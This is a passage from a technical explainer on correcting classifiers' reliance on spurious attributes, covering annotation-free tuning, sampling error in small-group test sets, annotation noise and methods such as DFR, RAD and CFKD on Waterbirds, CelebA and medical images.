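The converse is false. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would have a ClassDiff of zero, a worst-class accuracy of 95 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of zero. On the official validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, it would score 50 per cent on each class, so worst-class accuracy would reveal the problem but ClassDiff would still be zero. Li and colleagues found that a low ClassDiff went with a high worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks and in every controlled setting they tried, so this extreme seems not to occur in real networks,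 although neither rule guarantees that.

Another approach is to infer groups for the validation set and tune by performance on the worst group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called EVaLS. The method retrains the last layer on the held-out examples with the highest losses in each class, which tend to come from minority groups, and those with the lowest, which tend to come from majority groups. For tuning, it splits a separate portion of the validation set into two parts that differ strongly in how the original network's predictions relate to the correct classes. Dividing each part by class gives four inferred groups on a two-class task.

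These groups are rough but were enough for tuning, as the table shows. On the datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share of a class differed by 29 points on average between the two halves, compared with 100 points if the groups were true. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with annotated tuning and then without.

| Method | How it tunes without annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
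|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | ClassDiff | 86.8 / 87.1 | 78.7 / 75.4 | 68.1 / 66.5 |
| BAM | ClassDiff | 89.2 / 89.1 | 83.5 / 80.1 | 71.2 / 70.8 |
| EVaLS | Inferred groups | 89.4 / 88.4 | 84.6 / 85.3 | – |

The JTT figures come from Li and colleagues' own runs. The only losses above two points are the two on CelebA, where the standard deviation between runs without annotations was also about three points. On CivilComments, ClassDiff and annotated tuning gave identical results for both JTT and BAM. EVaLS lost 1.4 points on UrbanCars, again within the variation between runs.

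EVaLS has no MultiNLI result because its method of inferring groups fails on that dataset. The minority group's share differed between the halves by only one or two points in two of MultiNLI's three classes, and by less than one point in the rarer class of CivilComments. According to Ghaznavi and colleagues, this happens because the attributes in these datasets predict the class only weakly and so have little effect on the network's output. A team would need to annotate at least some examples to discover such a failure.

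*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) describes a similar approach that also labels the training set. It trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and trains each to reproduce the other's confident mistakes, which strengthens their reliance on the spurious attribute. The method uses the number of reproduced mistakes to choose the settings and the final mistakes to assign the groups. In the paper's experiments, existing methods did as well with these groups as with human annotations. Inferred groups have since become a common substitute. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for example, tunes several older methods on estimated groups wherever the true ones are unavailable.

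Having less to tune also helps. BAM's best Waterbirds result stayed between 88.6 and 90.2 per cent as the strength of its extra term varied from 0.5 to 100. When a method is this stable, choosing its settings with a poor validation set can do little harm.

### The sampling error of a test

All these comparisons rely on annotated test sets, and so would any team that wanted to know whether its own model had improved. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ random examples from that group has a standard error of

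$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to a model that is right 88 per cent of the time.

| Examples | Where a group of this size occurs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Blond men in 5% of the CelebA validation set | 10.8 |
| 91 | Blond men in half of the CelebA validation set | 3.4 |
| 180 | Blond men in the CelebA test set | 2.4 |
| 642 | Waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set | 1.3 |

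Even the full CelebA test set, with nearly 20,000 photographs, gives a 95 per cent margin of error of almost five points for accuracy on blond men. Reducing the standard error to two points would take 264 blond men. At the test set's proportions, that means annotating about 29,000 photographs at random, or 3,900 photographs of blond people. A standard error of five points takes only 42 blond men, or about 620 annotated photographs of blond people. That is enough to distinguish a model with 47 per cent accuracy from one with 88, but not to compare two good methods.

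The "±" figures in most papers don't include this error. They measure how much results vary when researchers retrain the model and test it on the same images. More runs therefore make the average more precise for those 180 blond men, but not for blond men in general.

Two methods tested on the same images share some of their sampling error, so the difference between them can be more precise than either score, though often only modestly. If two models disagree about 18 of the 180 blond men, the difference between their accuracies still has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A published lead of one or two points on CelebA amounts to two to four photographs, and DFR's shortfall of 0.6 points against Group DRO amounts to one.

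### The minimum of several noisy estimates

Worst-group accuracy has a further problem: on average, its measured value is too low. Each group's measured accuracy is right on average, but the reported figure is the lowest of them, and a group is more likely to come lowest when its sample happens to be hard. In symbols, with $A_g$ the true accuracy on group $g$ and $\hat A_g$ the measured one,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat A_g\Big]\;\le\;\min_g A_g$$

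Suppose a model's true accuracy is 88 per cent on each of four groups, and the test set has 91 examples per group. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 84.5 per cent. With 16 such groups, it will average about 82 per cent.

The bias is small when one group is clearly the worst, because the same group then scores lowest in nearly every sample. Comparisons therefore put methods at a greater disadvantage the more evenly they perform across groups. A second model with 86 per cent on one group and 95 on the other three would get a worst-group score of about 86 on average, so it would usually appear better than the first, although its worst group is two points worse.

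*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) analyses the same effect in measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups. Several common measures are too high on average because sampling noise makes groups look more different than they are. According to the paper, developers may then give up more overall accuracy than necessary to close gaps that are partly noise.

Tuning creates the opposite bias. The highest validation score is probably due partly to chance, so it tends to be too high. If 27 settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 3.4 points, the best score would be about seven points too high. Testing the models on the same images makes their errors related, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. A team therefore needs separate annotations for its final test, and these should count toward the annotation budget.

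Statistical models can make small test sets more informative by combining evidence from several groups. *Model-based metrics* (2021) presents this as a compromise between collecting more data and accepting extremely uncertain estimates for the smallest groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 examples. Such methods work best when a group's accuracy is roughly predictable from that of related groups, which a spurious correlation can prevent. For example, a model may do well on blond women and on non-blond men but badly on blond men, and an estimate that borrows from the first two groups could then overstate its accuracy on blond men.

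## When are a few annotations not enough?

A few annotations are not enough if the network has not learned the core feature, because retraining the last layer cannot add it. They can also fail if annotators make mistakes about as often as the minority group occurs within its class, or if the model relies on an attribute that nobody has annotated. In a 2026 comparison with eight training images per minority group, DFR had the lowest average score of five methods.

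### Networks that have not learned the core feature

DFR works on Waterbirds largely because the network was pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their experiments without this pretraining, and also with an ImageNet-pretrained network that had never trained on the dataset itself. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| How the network learned its features | Waterbirds, before DFR | Waterbirds, after DFR | CelebA, before DFR | CelebA, after DFR |
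|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| The dataset only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

DFR had the same annotated images in every row, so a shortage of annotations does not explain the drop to 53.9 per cent. The Waterbirds training set, with 4,795 images, is probably too small for a network to learn bird shapes starting from random weights. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and pretraining added only three points there. ImageNet features alone did well on Waterbirds, perhaps because ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, but fell 15 points short on CelebA.

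A very strong spurious correlation can also weaken the features. In Kirichenko and colleagues' coloured-digit experiments, DFR scored 93.8 per cent when the colour matched the class in 80 per cent of training images, but only 77.3 per cent when it always matched. The retraining images had random colours, so DFR had many mismatched examples in both cases.

A sharper failure appeared on the Dominoes images, each of which stacks two pictures. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious attribute. The bottom half determines the class and is harder to recognise. It shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on which of the three versions of the dataset is used. When the top digit matched the class in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, retraining the last layer did nearly as well as training a network on the bottom halves alone. When the digit always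 matched the class, the original networks had zero accuracy on the worst group. Retraining then gave high accuracy on the digits and clothes, but not on the vehicles.

A network can score well after retraining without having learned the core feature. A network trained only to tell 0 from 1 has general features, such as edges and strokes, that a new last layer can use for other pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a network and got 92.5 per cent on the digits, 92.1 on the clothes and 61.4 on the vehicles. When the correlation was perfect, the network trained on both halves scored about 99 per cent on the digits but did no better than this baseline on the clothes and vehicles. It had apparently learned little about cars and trucks that retraining on balanced data could use.

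Even a very large retraining set may not be enough. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. A ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on 1.2 million images with altered textures and raised this to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent.

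### Features that mix the lesion and the patch

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on recognising cancer in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images. They retrained the last layer on a validation set with 60 images per group.

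| Group | Accuracy before DFR | Accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, benign images without a patch became the worst group, at 77.7 per cent, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by 13 points rather than 21.

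After retraining, the model was more accurate on patched images in both classes. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since all the patches on malignant images were pasted. If so, the repair introduced a new spurious attribute.

Le and colleagues also examined which parts of an image activate individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images that had one, and DFR gave some of these mixed features large weights. The last layer has one weight per feature for this task, so it cannot keep a mixed feature's response to the lesion and drop its response to the patch unless other features cancel the patch response. Le and colleagues caution that the maps they used to locate these responses may be inaccurate.

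Earlier layers may contain cleaner features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, collect features from every layer, use group-balanced data to select the most useful ones, and fit a linear classifier to them. Their worst-group accuracy was higher than DFR's on CelebA (88.6 per cent against 86.0) but lower on Waterbirds (90.9 against 92.8). On HAM10000, a set of skin images, it was 69.7 per cent against DFR's 67.3, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. Hameed and colleagues did not test smaller annotated sets, where choosing among many more features could be harder.

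### Mistakes in the group annotations

Even a low error rate can fill a small group with the wrong examples. Suppose that two classes are equally common and each contains a minority group that makes up a share $\pi$ of all the data. If annotators record the wrong value of the spurious attribute with probability $p$, the share of the data that they assign to each minority group is

$$\underbrace{(1-p)\,\pi}_{\text{true minority}}+\underbrace{p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)}_{\text{mislabelled majority}}$$

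If a minority group makes up 1 per cent of the data and 5 per cent of group labels are wrong, correctly labelled minority examples make up 0.95 per cent of the data and majority examples mislabelled as that minority make up 2.45 per cent. Majority examples are therefore 72 per cent of the recorded minority group. If a team then balances the four groups by their recorded labels, each true minority group makes up only 7 per cent of the balanced set instead of 25 per cent.

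In general, once the annotation error rate exceeds the minority group's share of its class, most examples labelled as minority actually belong to the majority. That share is 2 per cent in this example and about 6 per cent for blond men in CelebA. It is 50 per cent in the Waterbirds validation set, so experiments that use it will tend to understate the harm from annotation errors.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed how wrong group annotations affect last-layer retraining. They modelled each group's features as a cloud of points, with the same spread for every group, and assumed unlimited data. Under these assumptions, as the share of wrong annotations rises from zero to one half, the worst-group accuracy of group balancing falls smoothly to that of standard training. Annotation errors do equal harm whether groups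 are balanced by discarding majority examples or by giving minority examples more weight.

But the harm at realistic error rates may be modest. In the example above, the minority group's share still rises from 1 to 7 per cent. SSA's predicted group of blond men was mostly wrong, but the final model did almost as well as one trained with full annotation.

A second check of the minority groups could remove most of the mistakes. In the example, annotators would re-examine the 3.4 per cent of the data assigned to each minority group. If their second mistakes were independent of their first, the share of true minority examples in those groups would rise from 28 to about 88 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because annotators would probably mislabel ambiguous images both times.

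Stromberg and colleagues' own remedy, regularised annotation of domains (RAD), does not use group annotations for fitting:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the network's features with a very strong ℓ1 penalty, so that it keeps only a few features. These tend to be the spurious ones.
2. Treat the examples that this classifier gets wrong as the minority.
3. Fit a new last layer to all the examples, with more weight on that minority and another ℓ1 penalty.

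*For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* (2024) reports that, on several datasets, RAD beats methods that rely on group annotations when only 5 per cent of those annotations are wrong. But the advice in the title applies only to fitting. Tuning the methods still required correct group annotations for a separate half of each validation set, which on CelebA is about 9,900 photographs. A team with that many reliable annotations could use some of them to fit the last layer instead.

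### Wrong class labels

RAD depends on correct class labels, as do other methods that look for minority examples among a model's mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images belong to minority groups and that 10 per cent of all class labels are wrong. Even a classifier that recognises every majority image correctly will appear to get about 98 of them wrong, far more than the 20 minority images it could find. Giving more weight to all these apparent mistakes would mostly train the last layer on wrong labels.

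In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) first correct the class labels by replacing each example's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. A trained network places most images of a class close together, so a mislabelled image usually has correctly labelled neighbours. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, one round of voting corrected most of the errors on CelebA and Waterbirds. It worked less well on coloured digits, whose classes form less distinct clusters. Combining this correction with RAD gives KNN-RAD, which did better than AFR in Jo and colleagues' test with 30 per cent of labels flipped.

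The same majority vote among neighbours is less suitable for correcting group annotations. Standard training is designed to separate classes, not the groups within them. The neighbours of a blond man's photograph may therefore be mostly blond women, in which case the vote would replace a correct annotation with a wrong one.

### Several shortcuts, or one that nobody has named

Annotating several spurious attributes at once soon becomes impractical, because each added attribute makes the rarest group rarer. In the earlier example, where each attribute points to the wrong class in 5 per cent of a class's examples, going from two attributes to three raises the number of annotations needed to find 20 of the rarest examples from 8,000 to 160,000.

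A team could annotate just one of the attributes, but balancing that attribute can make another one more misleading. Suppose that 60 per cent of photographs of waterbirds on land are dark, compared with 10 per cent in every other group. In the skewed training data, where 5 per cent of waterbirds are on land, 12.5 per cent of waterbird images and 10 per cent of landbird images are dark, so darkness barely predicts the class. After group balancing, half of the waterbirds are on land, and 35 per cent of waterbird images are dark, compared with 10 per cent of landbird images. Darkness now helps predict the class, although it has nothing to do with the bird and nobody annotated it.

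In a small sample, features unrelated to the class can correlate with it by chance. With 32 images divided equally between two classes, each such feature has about a 1 per cent chance of a correlation of at least 0.45, in either direction. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so about five would reach that threshold by chance. With the 532 images of a balanced Waterbirds set, the corresponding threshold is only 0.11.

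In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to methods such as DFR, that a handful of minority examples cannot represent the variety within their group and giving them more weight adds none. They also object that people may be unable to obtain group labels, especially if they don't know the spurious attribute, and that each additional attribute divides the data into smaller groups.

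Their alternative, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new examples. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the network's prediction. A person or another model, called the teacher, then judges whether the true class has changed. For example, the generator might make a blond woman look like a man, and the network might then classify the image as "not blond". The hair is still blond, so the teacher rejects the new prediction, and the altered image is added to the training set with the label "blond". This can add examples to a minority group that had none, a case in which DFR cannot be used.

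CFKD needs no group annotations, but a human teacher may have to do more work than annotating groups would take. The 2026 experiments described below generated four altered images for each of 1,000 originals in most datasets. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images, whereas annotating the group of every original would take 1,000 judgments. The extra work may be justified when nobody can name the spurious attribute, because the teacher does not need to know it in advance.

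The objection about several attributes is plausible, but Bender and colleagues did not test it directly, because each of their datasets had one known spurious attribute. CFKD also improved accuracy when they removed the correlation with that attribute. They take this as a sign that CFKD corrected for other, unidentified spurious attributes.

### A comparison with eight rare training examples

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five correction methods on very small datasets. One of its two authors, Sidney Bender, also developed CFKD.

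| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue image | Hospital, which affects the colours |
| Follicles | Developmental stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets came in two versions, one with a minority group in every class and one with a minority group in only one class. These eight versions are the 1,000-image datasets from the earlier DFR results, with eight training images per minority group. Follicles, a real dataset of 1,507 images, kept its original proportions.

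Besides DFR, Group DRO and CFKD, the study tested two methods that look for the spurious attribute as a direction $v$ in the network's features. With true group labels, one way to find it is to take images from one class and subtract the average features of those without the attribute from the average of those with it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then replaces the features $a$ of every image with

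$$a-v\,v^\top(a-z)$$

where $v$ has length one and $z$ is the average for images without the attribute. This gives every image the same value along $v$, so later layers can no longer use that direction. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to changes along $v$.

The table averages the study's results over all nine datasets, in per cent. Average group accuracy gives each group equal weight.

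| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Datasets with the highest worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 0 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 1 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 3 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 4 |

CFKD is clearly ahead on average group accuracy, which the study used to rank the methods, but only three points ahead of RR-ClArC on worst-group accuracy. Unlike the other methods, it also had help from a teacher network trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation, which a team with only biased data would not have. On the version of Camelyon17 with one minority group, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

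DFR ranked low partly because it was retrained on images that the network had already memorised. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it started from the trained network instead of training a new one. The two ClArC methods may have done better because it is easier to roughly estimate one direction from eight images than to determine the 512 weights of a last layer.

All the methods except CFKD needed group labels for the whole dataset, so someone would have had to annotate about 800 training images to find the eight rare ones.

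With only two validation images per minority group, choosing settings was often close to guessing. The problem was worst for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings. Even on Follicles, which had more validation images, the chosen version of P-ClArC had an average group accuracy of 76.6 per cent, while another version would have reached 81.1 per cent.

Automatic group labels did not solve the annotation problem. The clustering method SpRAy gave usable labels on only five of the nine datasets, and usually only after a person drew the clusters by hand. It often grouped CelebA Blond photographs by background colour instead of gender, and often grouped images in one version of Camelyon17 by whether they had a black bar across them. These attributes may have been additional shortcuts that arose from drawing small samples. SpRAy can therefore reveal attributes that nobody thought to annotate,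 even when it fails to find the intended one.

### Larger pretrained models

Better features could reduce the number of annotations needed, but there is little evidence for this. Bender and colleagues tested the idea on Camelyon17 with UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. The data were again 1,000 images with very small minority groups. The table shows average group accuracy in per cent.

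| Network | Before correction | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from random weights | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| UNI, features unchanged | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| UNI, fine-tuned on the 1,000 images | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 |

Without any group annotations, a linear classifier on UNI's features did almost as well as the small network did after DFR, and applying DFR to the UNI classifier added only three points. Fine-tuning UNI on the skewed images lowered its accuracy, and DFR recovered very little of the loss. Large models can also learn the spurious attribute. Bender and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models pretrained on tissue images encode differences between scanners and laboratories.

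The size of UNI's advantage over the ResNet-18 after DFR is uncertain. The 2026 study reports a DFR score of 63.2 per cent instead of 71.9 for the ResNet-18 on what appears to be the same task, although its scores for the uncorrected network and the other methods are the same. With the lower figure, UNI's advantage would be about ten points rather than two.

Kirichenko and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, for their text experiments, so their results are a poor guide to how many annotations a current language model would need. A direct test would measure how many annotated examples an older and a newer model each need to reach the same worst-group accuracy.
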